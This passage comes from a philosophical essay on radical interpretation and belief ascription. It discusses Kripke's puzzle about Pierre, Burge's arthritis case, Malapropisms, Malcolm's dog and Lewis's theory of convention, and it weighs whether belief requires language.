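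In practice, an interpreter can settle on one interpretation because people resemble each other. She expects a human speaker to notice whole rabbits and to be interested in the events on the news, because she would be. Ludwig accepts that this would drastically reduce the alternatives, but observes that it also changes the method. The interpreter now relies on knowledge of her own thoughts and assumes that the speaker's are similar, which is more than anyone could learn by watching behaviour without assumptions about the speaker's psychology. She still has to settle beliefs and meanings at once, so the argument that they have to be worked out together survives. But Davidson said that no further fact could make the best interpretation wrong, on the grounds that behaviour in its surroundings contained all the evidence there was, and an interpreter who has to draw on her similarity to the speaker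 cannot appeal to those grounds.

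## Cases where words and beliefs come apart

An interpreter with a good overall theory of a speaker's language might expect to be able to read off a belief from any sentence the speaker accepts. Everyday belief reports make this look easy. If Peter says "God exists" and means it, we report that Peter believes that God exists, simply by removing the quotation marks. In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), the American philosopher Saul Kripke stated the rule behind such reports, now usually called the disquotation principle: a normal speaker of English who sincerely assents to "p" after reflection believes that p. Kripke thought this self-evident, but only under several conditions:

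- The speaker is sincere, and so is not lying, acting or being ironic.
- The speaker has reflected, so the assent is not a slip or a moment's confusion.
- The sentence has no ambiguous words, and none like "you" whose reference shifts. Someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that whoever reads this sentence is wonderful.
- The speaker uses every word in the standard way and combines the words by the usual grammar.
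- The speaker and the reporter speak the same language. As Quine pointed out, to repeat another person's words as a report of her belief is already to translate them, by the rule that each word translates itself.

An observer has to do most of an interpreter's work to know that the last two conditions hold, so the principle is more a short cut for people who can take the results of interpretation for granted than a way to avoid interpreting. When the conditions are in doubt, an interpreter has to choose whether to go by the speaker's own pattern of use, what the community means by the word, or whatever originally caused people to use it.

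### Pierre and London

Kripke's main example is Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a splendid distant city and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly district of London where nobody knows French. He picks up English from his neighbours without translating, learns to call the city he lives in "London", and assents to "London is not pretty". He does not take back what he said in French, because he assumes Londres is a different city.

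To report Pierre's French beliefs in English, we need a principle of translation as well: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is also true. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. On reflection, Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By the French version of the disquotation principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the principle of translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
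4. On reflection, Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre has contradictory beliefs. But we can suppose that he is a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Logic alone will not show him that one of these beliefs is false, because he doesn't know that Londres is London. In another version of Kripke's case, Pierre says in France only that if New York is pretty, Londres is too. Once he also says "London is not pretty", we would credit him with both premises of a simple argument that New York is not pretty. Yet Pierre would commit a fallacy if he drew that conclusion.

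A stronger form of the disquotation principle makes matters worse. It adds that a speaker who isn't reticent will assent to "p" if she believes that p, so that failure to assent shows lack of belief. Two more steps follow:

6. Pierre is not disposed to assent to "London is pretty", and he is not being reticent.
7. So it is not the case that Pierre believes that London is pretty.

Statement 7 contradicts statement 3. The inconsistency is now in our own account of Pierre, and we can't blame it on him.

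Withdrawing one of the reports doesn't help much. If we deny that Pierre believes that London is pretty, we have to say either that he has changed his mind since leaving France or that he never believed it. But he still repeats everything he ever said in French as firmly as before. And if he never believed it, we can't credit any French speaker with the belief until we know that she won't move to England and make the same mistake. If we instead deny that he believes that London is not pretty, an electric shock that wiped out his French and his memories of France would leave him just like his neighbours, who do believe it. The shock would then have given him a new belief by destroying some of his memories, which is absurd. Denying him both beliefs raises both sets of problems.

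We can say that Pierre believes the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not. Kripke accepts that this description is true and may in a sense be complete. But it doesn't answer the question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

Kripke shows that the puzzle can arise even if Pierre associates the same facts with both names, so we cannot explain it in general by saying that different facts give the names different meanings for him. Pierre might have learned each name as the name of England's largest city, which contains Buckingham Palace. The puzzle still arises if he thinks that "Angleterre" and "England" are different countries, and that "le Palais de Buckingham", which he pronounces in the French way, is a different palace from Buckingham Palace.

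Kripke's puzzle can also arise within a single language. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist. From other people, he hears about a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, and since he doubts that politicians are musical, he wrongly concludes that these were two different men. Peter will assent both to "Paderewski had musical talent" and to "Paderewski had no musical talent", depending on which man he thinks is under discussion. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, infers that translation is irrelevant to the puzzle, and draws on Davidson's doubts about disquotation.

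Interpreting Pierre's words by the community's usage means attributing contradictory beliefs to him, because French speakers use "Londres" for London. Interpreting them by their causal source has the same result, because both names reached Pierre through chains of speakers that began with the same city. Even a full theory of truth for Pierre's two languages would not help. It would have separate axioms assigning London as the referent of "Londres" and of "London", so it would imply that "Londres est jolie" is true if and only if "London is not pretty" is false. Even if all its T-sentences were correct, the theory would omit the fact that Pierre does not connect the two names. The principle of charity gives the interpreter a reason not to report that Pierre contradicts himself, but it doesn't provide an English sentence to report instead.

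Kripke contrasts Pierre's case, in which every available report of his beliefs seems wrong, with the indeterminacy that Davidson readily accepted, in which several theories all interpret a speaker correctly.

Some philosophers reply that we should not have inferred belief from assent. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre, and some reason to think he has neither. Anyone who takes this view has to explain why Pierre's old neighbours in France, who use the same sentence on the same grounds, do believe that London is pretty.

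Graeme Forbes gave another reply in 1994, according to The Logic Museum's bibliography of the puzzle. He argued, against Keith Donnellan, that the puzzle is about the trouble other people have in reporting a confused person's beliefs, rather than the nature of belief. This view has some merit, because we know what Pierre would say in either language, what he would infer, and that he might well save up for a holiday in Londres. We lack only a satisfactory way to report what he believes about the city using our one name for it.

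### Arthritis in the thigh

Pierre uses each name just as the people around him do, but Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man who uses a word wrongly. He has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He tells his doctor that he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

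Burge then asks us to imagine the man living in a different community, where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one he thinks he has in his thigh. His body, his pains and every occasion on which he heard or said the word are the same as before. Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, calls this wider class of ailments "tharthritis". When the man says "I have arthritis in my thigh" in this community, he is expressing a belief about tharthritis rather than arthritis, since no word he knows means arthritis. That belief may well be true. Because the man's belief is different even though nothing inside him is, Burge concludes that what people believe depends partly on how others in their society use words.

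An interpreter who wants to avoid this conclusion can go by the man's own usage and say that he means tharthritis in both communities. That would explain why he applies the word to his thigh, but not how he reacts at the doctor's. If "arthritis" were his private word for tharthritis, he could have told the doctor that the condition he meant does occur in thighs. Instead he behaves like someone who has found out that he was wrong about his leg. If the interpreter goes by the community's usage, the man falsely believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, and his reaction makes sense.

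The causal source of the man's word is less definite. He learned the word from conversation and reading, and we can trace it back through other speakers to people with inflamed joints, so in this sense its source is arthritis. But we could also take the source to be whatever typically causes him to use the word, which now includes his thigh.

### Why Burge defers to the community and Davidson does not

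Burge justifies following the community's usage by pointing out that people hold one another, and themselves, to its standards when they disagree about how to use a word. He says this involves "a certain responsibility to communal practice". He also thinks it is normal for people to have beliefs involving notions they have only partly mastered. Many patients have only a vague idea of what arthritis is, and it would be odd to say that none of them believes they have it. Whether partial mastery amounts to understanding a word is a further question.

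Davidson replied in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, using a mistake he had once made himself. He had long thought that arthritis was joint inflammation caused by calcium deposits, and did not know that gout counted as arthritis. Suppose he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, had both told a man called Smith that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's view, they would have expressed the same belief. But if a doctor had to diagnose Carl by telephone, Smith might mislead the doctor by saying only that both men believed Carl had arthritis. Smith would do better to add that Davidson thinks arthritis has to come from calcium deposits. Davidson took the need for this addition to show that the simple report wasn't quite right. He thought we often take people at their word because it is less trouble and little depends on it.

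Davidson recognised that Burge can call the simple report true but misleading, just as it is true but misleading to say that a driver had a drink before setting off if the drink was tea. Davidson thought this answer overlooked how much a belief's content depends on the believer's other beliefs, and that no simple rule could therefore ascribe beliefs one at a time. This is a reasonable objection to the disquotation principle, but it does not show that Davidson and Arthur meant different things by "arthritis". If they did, they would not be disagreeing about what causes arthritis, as they certainly seem to be.

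Davidson did not deny that people hold each other to common standards, but he thought this does not determine what a speaker has in mind. He explained the practice in other ways. It is often reasonable to expect people to know what their words mean, and so to treat them as committed to things they never believed, much as we hold someone to a contract she hasn't read properly. Parents and good citizens may encourage standard usage because they think it helps people communicate, and speakers who want to be understood often have reason to use words as their hearers do.

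Davidson also worried about self-knowledge. If public meanings fix our beliefs as Burge says, then someone who misunderstands a word also misunderstands the beliefs he uses it to express, and such misunderstandings are common. Davidson thought this was incompatible with the authority people normally have about their own minds.

But Davidson himself believed that what we think depends partly on causes outside us, including facts about them that we may not know, and he argued that we can still know what we think. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a belief can be a state of a person even though we identify it partly by its causes. If a woman says of the liquid in her glass, "I believe it's water", she is right about what she believes, because whatever gives "water" its meaning when she says "It's water" also gives it its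 meaning when she reports the belief. The same seems to be true of Burge's patient when he says "I believe I have arthritis in my thigh", so Davidson's worry about self-knowledge is not a strong objection to Burge.

Jackman argues that the two views are compatible. Davidson wrote that other people's usage affects what a speaker means only if she intends to be interpreted as they would be. Jackman agrees, and adds that most of us do intend this most of the time. If someone keeps calling stools "chairs" after people have told her that this is unusual, and warns newcomers about it, it would be perverse to say that she falsely believes that stools are chairs. The patient is different because he has gone to an expert for an opinion and is relying on the expert's use of the word. But when he complains to his brother that the cold makes his arthritis worse, we might do better to interpret him as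 talking about the pains in his knuckles and thigh. On this view, the community's usage matters because the speaker relies on it. Jackman thinks that Burge may well agree, since Burge also stresses people's attitudes to their community's conventions.

This compromise is plausible, but the interpreter can't decide whether to use the community's meaning until she knows whether the speaker intends to defer, and she has to discover this while interpreting him. Jackman suggests looking at which sentences he gives up when he finds that they conflict. A defender of Davidson could reply that when the patient accepts the doctor's correction, he changes what he means simply to make conversation easier. But Burge notes that the patient could have died as soon as he mentioned his fear. If he meant arthritis then, that was not because of anything he did later, though it may have been because of what he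 would have done.

### Elms and beeches

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example in which a speaker depends even more heavily on other people. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, as they do for people who know about trees. Someone in this position might point to a beech and say, "That's an elm."

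If the interpreter considers only how the speaker uses the word "elm", she might decide that it means something like "big leafy tree" to him, and that his belief is true. But by the same reasoning "beech" also means "big leafy tree" to him, so her interpretation can't make sense of his certainty that elms are not beeches. She therefore has a reason to look at what other people mean by these words, even if she is interested only in him. If she interprets him by the community's usage, he has a false belief that the tree is an elm and a true belief that elms and beeches are different.

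She will usually get the same result from the word's causal source, as long as she ignores the beech that prompted this remark and looks at how the word reached him from people who were talking about elms. The two methods could give different results if, say, a careless gardener had taught him the word by pointing at beeches. Davidson gave a good deal of weight to the circumstances in which a word is learned. Jackman quotes him as saying that he would mean porcupine by "porcupine", because of the environment in which he learned the word, even if he also applied it to echidnas.

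Davidson agreed that experts fix what most of us refer to by "elm" and "beech", but he didn't think language depends on such arrangements. If everybody meant by "elm" whatever other people meant by it, the word would refer to nothing, so some speakers must connect it directly with trees. He also thought it elitist to suggest that people who are less educated or less well off don't really know what they mean. The charge of elitism is more persuasive when experts want to overrule speakers' own established use of a word, but someone who can't tell elms from beeches has no such use.

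### A nice derangement of epitaphs

In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop speaks proudly of "a nice derangement of epitaphs", by which she means a nice arrangement of epithets. If we applied the disquotation principle to her remark, we would conclude that she believes she has produced a disordered set of inscriptions for tombs. We would get this result whether we took the meaning of "epitaph" from the community's usage or from the word's causal source, since she presumably got the word from people who used it for inscriptions on tombs. We can report her actual belief only if we go by what she means by her words on this occasion.

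Davidson argued in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* that this is what her words literally mean when she says them. He used "first meaning" for the interpretation that a speaker intends the hearer to give the words, as distinct from whatever else the speaker hopes to achieve by saying them. When Diogenes told Alexander to stand out of his sun, he intended Alexander to take the words as a request to move. He intended the request to get Alexander to move, and he intended that, Davidson suggests, to leave a good anecdote to posterity. Only the first of these intentions determines the words' first meaning.

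Most philosophers would say that first meanings depend systematically on a sentence's words and structure, that speaker and hearer share them, and that both learned them in advance as conventions. Malapropisms led Davidson to reject the last of these claims. In his terms, a hearer's prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker, and the passing theory is how the hearer actually does so. Someone who has never met Mrs Malaprop has a prior theory on which "epitaph" means an inscription on a tomb, but on hearing her he adopts a passing theory on which it means an epithet. They understand each other if she intends him to use this passing theory, even if his prior theory doesn't fully match hers.

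Davidson used a theory of a whole language to explain a single slip because, when Mrs Malaprop says "epitaph" for "epithet", the word takes on the entire role of "epithet". If she adds that not one of her epitaphs was unkind, the hearer has to understand that she is talking about the words she uses for people, and that her remark would be false if she had called somebody a fool out of spite. Davidson thought that only a complete theory could describe this understanding, even if the hearer never uses the theory again.

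Speakers can't mean just anything they like. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" to Alice and then claims that "glory" means "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson thought Humpty Dumpty could not have meant this, because he knew Alice could not work it out. But Donnellan, replying to a critic, remarked that he could end his article with "There's glory for you" and readers would know what he meant, because they had just been reading about Humpty Dumpty.

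Mrs Malaprop and Burge's patient both misuse a word out of ignorance, and both would presumably accept correction, so their willingness to defer does not explain why we interpret them differently. What each would change after being corrected explains it better. If somebody told Mrs Malaprop what an epitaph is, she would say she had meant epithets, changing the word but keeping the belief, whereas the patient would keep the word and give up the belief.

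Davidson drew the radical conclusion that a language, in the sense of a set of shared conventions that people learn and then apply, does not explain how they communicate. He argued that when two people understand each other, they share a passing theory that neither learned beforehand, and they may not share what they did learn beforehand. In his view, people arrive at passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", and there is no longer a clear boundary between knowing a language and knowing one's way around the world. This probably goes too far. We understand Mrs Malaprop because "epitaphs" sounds like "epithets" and because we already know what both words ordinarily mean. Davidson agreed that such knowledge is essential, and that when we order coffee from a stranger we can do little better than rely on standard usage. He has a good argument that prior knowledge of a language is not always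 enough for interpretation, but people may still need to share much of that knowledge.

### Choosing the language

In all these cases, the interpreter can rule out many interpretations by considering what else the speaker says. The patient can't mean cancer by "arthritis", because he says that arthritis is better to have than cancer of the liver. If Pierre says that Londres is the capital of the country across the Channel, he is unlikely to be talking about Lisbon. But this evidence doesn't always decide between the remaining interpretations, such as arthritis and tharthritis, because one belongs to a theory of English as doctors use it and the other to a theory of how one man talks.

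According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's considered view was that an interpreter's subject is a single person over a given stretch of time. On this view, what we call German is roughly a generalization from the ways many individuals speak. But the view leaves open how long the stretch should be. Tharthritis may fit what the patient says quite well if the interpreter considers only the days before his appointment, but arthritis fits better if she includes the appointment.

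The patient has made a mistake about his thigh on one theory but may have made none on the other, so the interpreter can't use whichever theory suits her purpose, as she could with Fahrenheit and Celsius. Anyone who accepts the constitution thesis must therefore explain why one of these languages is the right one for interpreting him. Jackman proposes that the right language depends on how far the speaker relies on others. This gives sensible answers for the patient and for the person who can't tell elms from beeches, and it also allows for Mrs Malaprop if we count what she would do after a correction. It does not help with Pierre, who relies on two communities at once and uses each community's name for London exactly as its speakers do.

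## Whether beliefs can be ascribed without a theory of meaning

To find out what Pierre, Mrs Malaprop and Burge's patient believe, an interpreter has to decide what their words mean. A dog has no words to interpret, yet people readily say that a dog thinks its owner is at the door. No such report is literally true if Davidson's language thesis is right. If the thesis is wrong, some beliefs come before language, and we may be able to explain what words mean by starting from what people believe and want, as Lewis tried to do.

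### A dog at the wrong tree

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog misses this, puts its front paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. Anyone watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would be right. Davidson (1975) discussed the story in *Thought and Talk*, with a squirrel in place of the cat, and returned to it in *Rational Animals* (1982). He accepted that we have no better way to explain what the dog does, but denied that the dog literally has the belief. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument in several versions, which come to roughly this:

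1. A creature can want, fear or intend something only if it has some beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that what it believes could be false.
3. To understand this, it must have the concept of belief, which is the idea of a state that may or may not match the facts.
4. A creature can acquire that concept only by interpreting the speech of others, and so must have a language.
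5. So a creature without a language has no beliefs, and no desires, fears or intentions either.

The first step is fairly safe, since a dog can hardly want to catch a cat if it has no idea that there is a cat. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, defends the second with the example of an earthworm that eats poison. The worm has not mistaken the poison for food. The poison was a stimulus that made it eat, and only an observer would call this a mistake. If the ability to tell things apart were enough for having concepts, sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night. Davidson concludes that a believer must be able to make mistakes from its own point of view, and so must have some grasp, however inarticulate, of the difference between what it thinks and what is so.

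The earthworm example is a good reason to think that belief takes more than reacting differently to different things, but a weaker reason to think that it takes a concept of belief. If the cat yowls from the maple, Malcolm's dog will leave the oak and run across, so it can correct a mistake even if it never thinks of it as one. Davidson could answer that a thermostat also corrects itself. But what the dog does next depends on what it has seen, where it has already looked and how much it wants the cat, and a thermostat's behavior doesn't depend on anything similar.

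Davidson supported step 4 by pointing to how an interpreter uses the concept of belief. When someone in the village with the slow clock says "It's noon" at one o'clock, the interpreter can keep the usual meaning of "noon" only by attributing a false belief to the speaker. But the person at the window also needs the concept, to explain why a dog is barking at a tree with no cat in it. This example does not refute step 4, because that person has a language, but it does show that the concept has uses apart from interpreting speech.

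Davidson also appealed to triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other. When their responses differ, it becomes possible to think that one of them is wrong. Roskies objects that triangulation does not seem to require speech, since two animals might respond to each other in this way while hunting. She adds that a creature must already regard the other as part of an outside world before it can learn anything from their disagreement. Davidson admitted in *Rational Animals* that he did not know how to show that communication was the only way to get the concept of objective truth. He said only that he had no idea how else one could get it, which leaves step 4 as a conjecture.

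### Surprise in infants

In the same essay, Davidson proposed surprise as a sign that a creature has the concept of belief. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty may simply change his mind. If he is surprised, Davidson argued, he also notices that what he finds differs from what he thought, and so has a belief about his earlier belief. Davidson held that every believer must be capable of this kind of surprise. If he was also right that the concept of belief requires language, only speakers should be capable of such surprise.

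Infants also seem able to grasp that what one takes to be so can differ from what is so. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen and then put a second toy behind the same screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. They also looked longer at wrong results for other small sums, and monkeys look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies argues that an infant who does this has formed an expectation, noticed that the scene does not match it, and given the scene more weight than the expectation. In her view this is enough to grasp the difference, and infants do it long before they speak.

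Davidson could say that a longer look shows only that the infant has registered a mismatch. But then an observer would need some other way to tell whether a creature was surprised in his sense, and surprise would no longer be a useful test. Couto (2022) notes that Davidson later dropped surprise and relied directly on the concept of belief.

It is also hard to say how much a creature must understand to have the concept of belief. Psychologists often test for it by telling a child about a boy who puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, somebody moves the chocolate to another cupboard. When asked where the boy will look, most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where the chocolate is now, and children usually answer correctly only from about age four. If a believer must be able to pass this test, a three-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" has no beliefs,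 which is very hard to accept.

Some psychologists think that the test demands too much of a child's language and self-control. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched for a toy in the right place although she had not seen it move there. If infants already understand false belief at that age, they have the concept before they have much language, and step 4 is false. Attempts to repeat findings of this kind have had mixed results, so it would be unwise to rely on them heavily. But Davidson's argument has a problem whether or not these findings hold up. Roskies concludes, persuasively, that it seems sound only because we understand "concept of belief" in an undemanding sense when we accept that believers need the concept, and in a demanding sense when we accept that the concept requires language.

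Couto defends Davidson by attributing a weaker claim to him, that nobody could ever confirm that animals think. On her reading, he never denied that they do. Young vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give the wrong alarm call, and adults appear to correct them. In Couto's view, no amount of observation would settle whether the young monkeys recognise their errors or the adults merely change their habits. Davidson compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither the tub nor the trainee acquires a concept.

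This reading is hard to reconcile with Davidson's statement that a creature must interpret another's speech to have thoughts at all, or with the constitution thesis, which he accepted. On that thesis, the best interpretation settles what a creature believes. So if no interpretation that gives the monkeys beliefs is better than one that doesn't, there is no further fact for a sceptic to be unsure about.

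### From the interpreter to the believer

Davidson usually investigated belief by asking what a radical interpreter would have to do. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, asks why this should tell us anything about belief itself. Davidson's interpreter has to assume that the speaker, Kurt, is largely rational, because otherwise she could not get started. Anyone who succeeds in interpreting Kurt will therefore find him largely rational. But to conclude that Kurt must be largely rational if he has beliefs, we also need to assume that an interpreter could succeed with anyone who has them. Similarly, a detective's need to assume that a criminal left some trace is no reason to believe that every criminal leaves one.

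Ellis argues that Davidson never independently supported the extra premise, and that when he came close, he appealed to interpretation again. Ellis allows that the premise may be true, but someone who thinks of beliefs as internal states has no reason to accept it.

Davidson once had a partial answer. In the early 1970s he wrote that "All understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation". If that were so, we would at least have no other way of learning what speakers think. But he later said that he did not mean to say anything directly about how people understand each other in real life. This made his account easier to believe, but it also removed one reason to think that what an interpreter must assume about belief is true of belief.

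### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed a different problem, in which we have to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. We start out knowing none of these, but we know everything about him as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his brain is doing, what has happened to him since birth and what he would do in other circumstances.

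No real investigator could be in this position. Lewis imagined one to dramatise the question of how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, wants and means. He openly assumed that they do, so that two physically identical people could not differ in their beliefs. He therefore did not need to infer anything about belief from the limits on what an interpreter can observe.

Karl's interpreter can solve the problem because beliefs, desires, words and actions are normally related in ways that everybody knows about. Lewis listed six constraints of this kind and thought that they were common-sense platitudes, although he stated some of them in technical terms:

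- Charity: Karl believes roughly what we would have believed if we had had his evidence, and his basic values are roughly ours. We should therefore credit him with the errors we would have made in his place, and allow for a different upbringing, which may have taught him to like raw eel.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves. If his arm goes up, raising it should have been at least as good as anything else he could have done then, judged by those beliefs and desires.
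- Truthfulness: some of Karl's beliefs and desires make him a party to a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: unless Karl has a reason for deception or secrecy, the sentences he is disposed to utter express things he believes.
- Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

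Lewis thought that Davidson's method made too little use of these constraints. It starts with sentences Karl holds true, then balances charity towards his beliefs against the simplicity of the theory of meaning. It leaves out what Karl's beliefs lead him to do apart from speaking, and that speech is a social practice. Lewis suspected that so many interpretations seemed to fit a speaker because Davidson had omitted these constraints. Davidson's later use of preferences partly answers this complaint.

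Lewis preferred to work in the opposite order. His interpreter first uses the principles of rationalization and charity to find Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as one kind of bodily movement among others. She then uses those beliefs and desires, along with the principles of truthfulness and generativity, to find what his sentences mean. Finally, she works out how Karl himself would express his beliefs. The first step does not seem restricted to speakers, so it could also be applied to Malcolm's dog.

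The first step is harder than it looks. Suppose Karl is teaching a class and makes the noises that mean, in his language, that there is no largest prime number. The interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that make it reasonable for him to make them. The obvious suggestion is that he wants his pupils to know this and believes they will learn it from the noises. But to be justified in crediting him with that belief, she has to know what the pupils would take the noises to convey, and then she has more or less discovered what the sentence means. Lewis was willing to give up the separate steps if necessary and let his all-knowing interpreter try out complete solutions until she found one that fitted. He mainly offered an order of explanation, in which Karl's words mean what they do because of what Karl and others believe and want. He did not show how an ordinary observer could learn Karl's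 opinions about prime numbers before learning his language.

Lewis also accepted less indeterminacy than Davidson did. He agreed that two grammars might give Karl's sentences the same truth conditions. He also agreed that if no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he did not believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still attribute different beliefs to Karl. If someone proved that this could happen, he said, it would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it.

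Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, made a further change. He took the best interpretation to be of a whole kind of creature, rather than an individual, and to identify beliefs with physical states. He illustrated this with a faulty pocket calculator. In every other calculator of the same model, a certain hardware state stores a certain number, but in the faulty one this state no longer has its usual effects. Lewis thought we should still say that the faulty calculator has the number stored when it is in that state. Similarly, Karl might believe that he is a fool, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief, because he is in the state that counts as this belief in people generally. This keeps a version of the constitution thesis, since what Karl believes still depends on the best interpretation.

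Lewis also returned to Kripke's Pierre. He was interested in beliefs that are in the head and govern behaviour, and thought that Pierre's belief, in this sense, is that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. Whether that city is London depends on where the name came from. If the name had come from Bristol, Pierre's psychology would have been the same. This is a sensible way to describe what guides Pierre's actions, but the belief is partly about a name, so a creature without language could not have it.

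### A convention of truthfulness and trust

Lewis still had to explain how beliefs and desires give words their meanings. For him, a language is simply a pairing of sentences with meanings, and there are countless possible languages that nobody speaks. A community uses one of them if its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes his explanation of truthfulness in a language as trying never to utter sentences that are not true in it. To be trusting in a language is to believe what its sentences mean when one hears them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six conditions for such a convention. With Lewis's example of "Ionlay!", a sentence that is true if a lion is present, they amount to the following:

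1. People say "Ionlay!" only if they believe that a lion is present, and come to believe this when they hear it.
2. They believe that the others do the same.
3. This belief gives each of them a reason to do it too.
4. Each of them would rather that everyone did it than that nearly everyone did.
5. Some other word would have served them just as well if everyone had used it that way.
6. All this is common knowledge among them.

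Someone who has seen a lion and wants to save the others has a reason to shout "Ionlay!" because she expects them to believe her. The others have a reason to believe her because they expect people who shout it to have seen a lion. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis had required only truthfulness, and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether Lewis had any good reasons for later adding trust. One reason may be that a speaker who wants to warn people needs her hearers to trust her, but gains nothing from the truthfulness of other speakers.

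Lewis's account is not circular if the interpreter can identify the beliefs and desires in these conditions without first knowing what the words mean. But it seems to require a lot of young children, who talk well before they can say where the boy in the false-belief task will look for his chocolate. Lewis partly allowed for this by not requiring Karl to believe that his partners expect him to have the right attitudes, as long as he doesn't believe that they expect otherwise.

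Armstrong (2015), in *Coordination, Triangulation, and Language Use*, contrasts Lewis's convention-based conception of language with Davidson's, which is based on triangulation. Mrs Malaprop is a difficulty for Lewis because her hearers understand that she means epithets by "epitaphs", although no convention gives the word that meaning. Lewis could reply that they rely partly on conventions for nearly every other word she uses, which is a reasonable answer for a theory of what language a population speaks.

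### Belief as a disposition to act

Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus, two other American philosophers, defined belief in terms of action in general, so that speech became just one of the ways in which a belief can show. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker defined belief and desire as a pair:

- Someone desires that P if they are disposed to do things that would tend to make P true, provided their beliefs were true.
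- Someone believes that P if they are disposed to do things that would tend to get them what they desire, provided P and their other beliefs were true.

Malcolm's dog fits both definitions. It is disposed to do what would bring it closer to the cat if the cat were in the oak. But because each definition mentions the other state, an observer can ascribe a different belief if she also ascribes a different desire. She could say that the dog believes there is no cat in the oak and just wants to bark at trees. Stalnaker therefore added that beliefs get their content partly from their causes, since under normal conditions a creature is in a given belief state only if things are as it believes. The dog last saw the cat running at the oak, and dogs in that position normally end up facing a tree with a cat in it.

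Marcus gave a simpler account in *Some Revisionary Proposals about Belief and Believing* (1990). She held that someone believes that a state of affairs obtains if, given their needs, desires and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it does. If a thirsty man and his dog both hurry towards a mirage in the desert, both believe that there is water ahead. Agreeing to a sentence is only one way of acting as if something is so. A man who assures us that a ladder is safe but won't set foot on it may not believe what he says, so Marcus could not accept the disquotation principle without restriction.

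Marcus's account also offers an answer to another of Davidson's arguments about Malcolm's dog. The oak may be both the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and he doubted that there is any definite belief to report if we have no way to answer. If the object of the belief is simply the cat's being up that tree, as Marcus's view suggests, it does not matter how the dog thinks of the tree. Roskies objects more generally that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it does not follow that belief requires sentences, unless nothing else has definite content. Jerry Fodor, for example, thought that animals could have an inner language of thought without being able to speak.

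These accounts allow for beliefs without a public language, which gives us good reason to reject the language thesis. They describe the dog's beliefs much better than Pierre's, since "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty" are about the same city, and only his way of thinking about it differs.

### Whether ordinary ascribers use a theory

Lewis thought that common sense contains a general theory of persons. In the 1980s Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued that people who ascribe beliefs may not need much of a theory, because they can imagine being in the other person's position and see what they would think. This is now usually called simulation. Goldman illustrated it with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees. Both reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane learns that his flight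 left on time, and Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Almost everyone says that Mr Tees will be more upset. Goldman doubted that people derive this answer from a theory of disappointment, since they can imagine how they would feel.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied that simulation should then work well wherever people resemble each other, but that it sometimes seems not to. Ellen Langer had found that people who chose their own lottery ticket wanted, on average, over four times as much to sell it as people who had been given one. Stich and Nichols reported that audiences who heard about the experiment did not expect this result, and suggested that the audiences were relying on a mistaken theory. Later researchers had trouble reproducing Langer's result, which weakens the example. People probably use both theory and simulation, and simulate more when they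 think the other person is like them.

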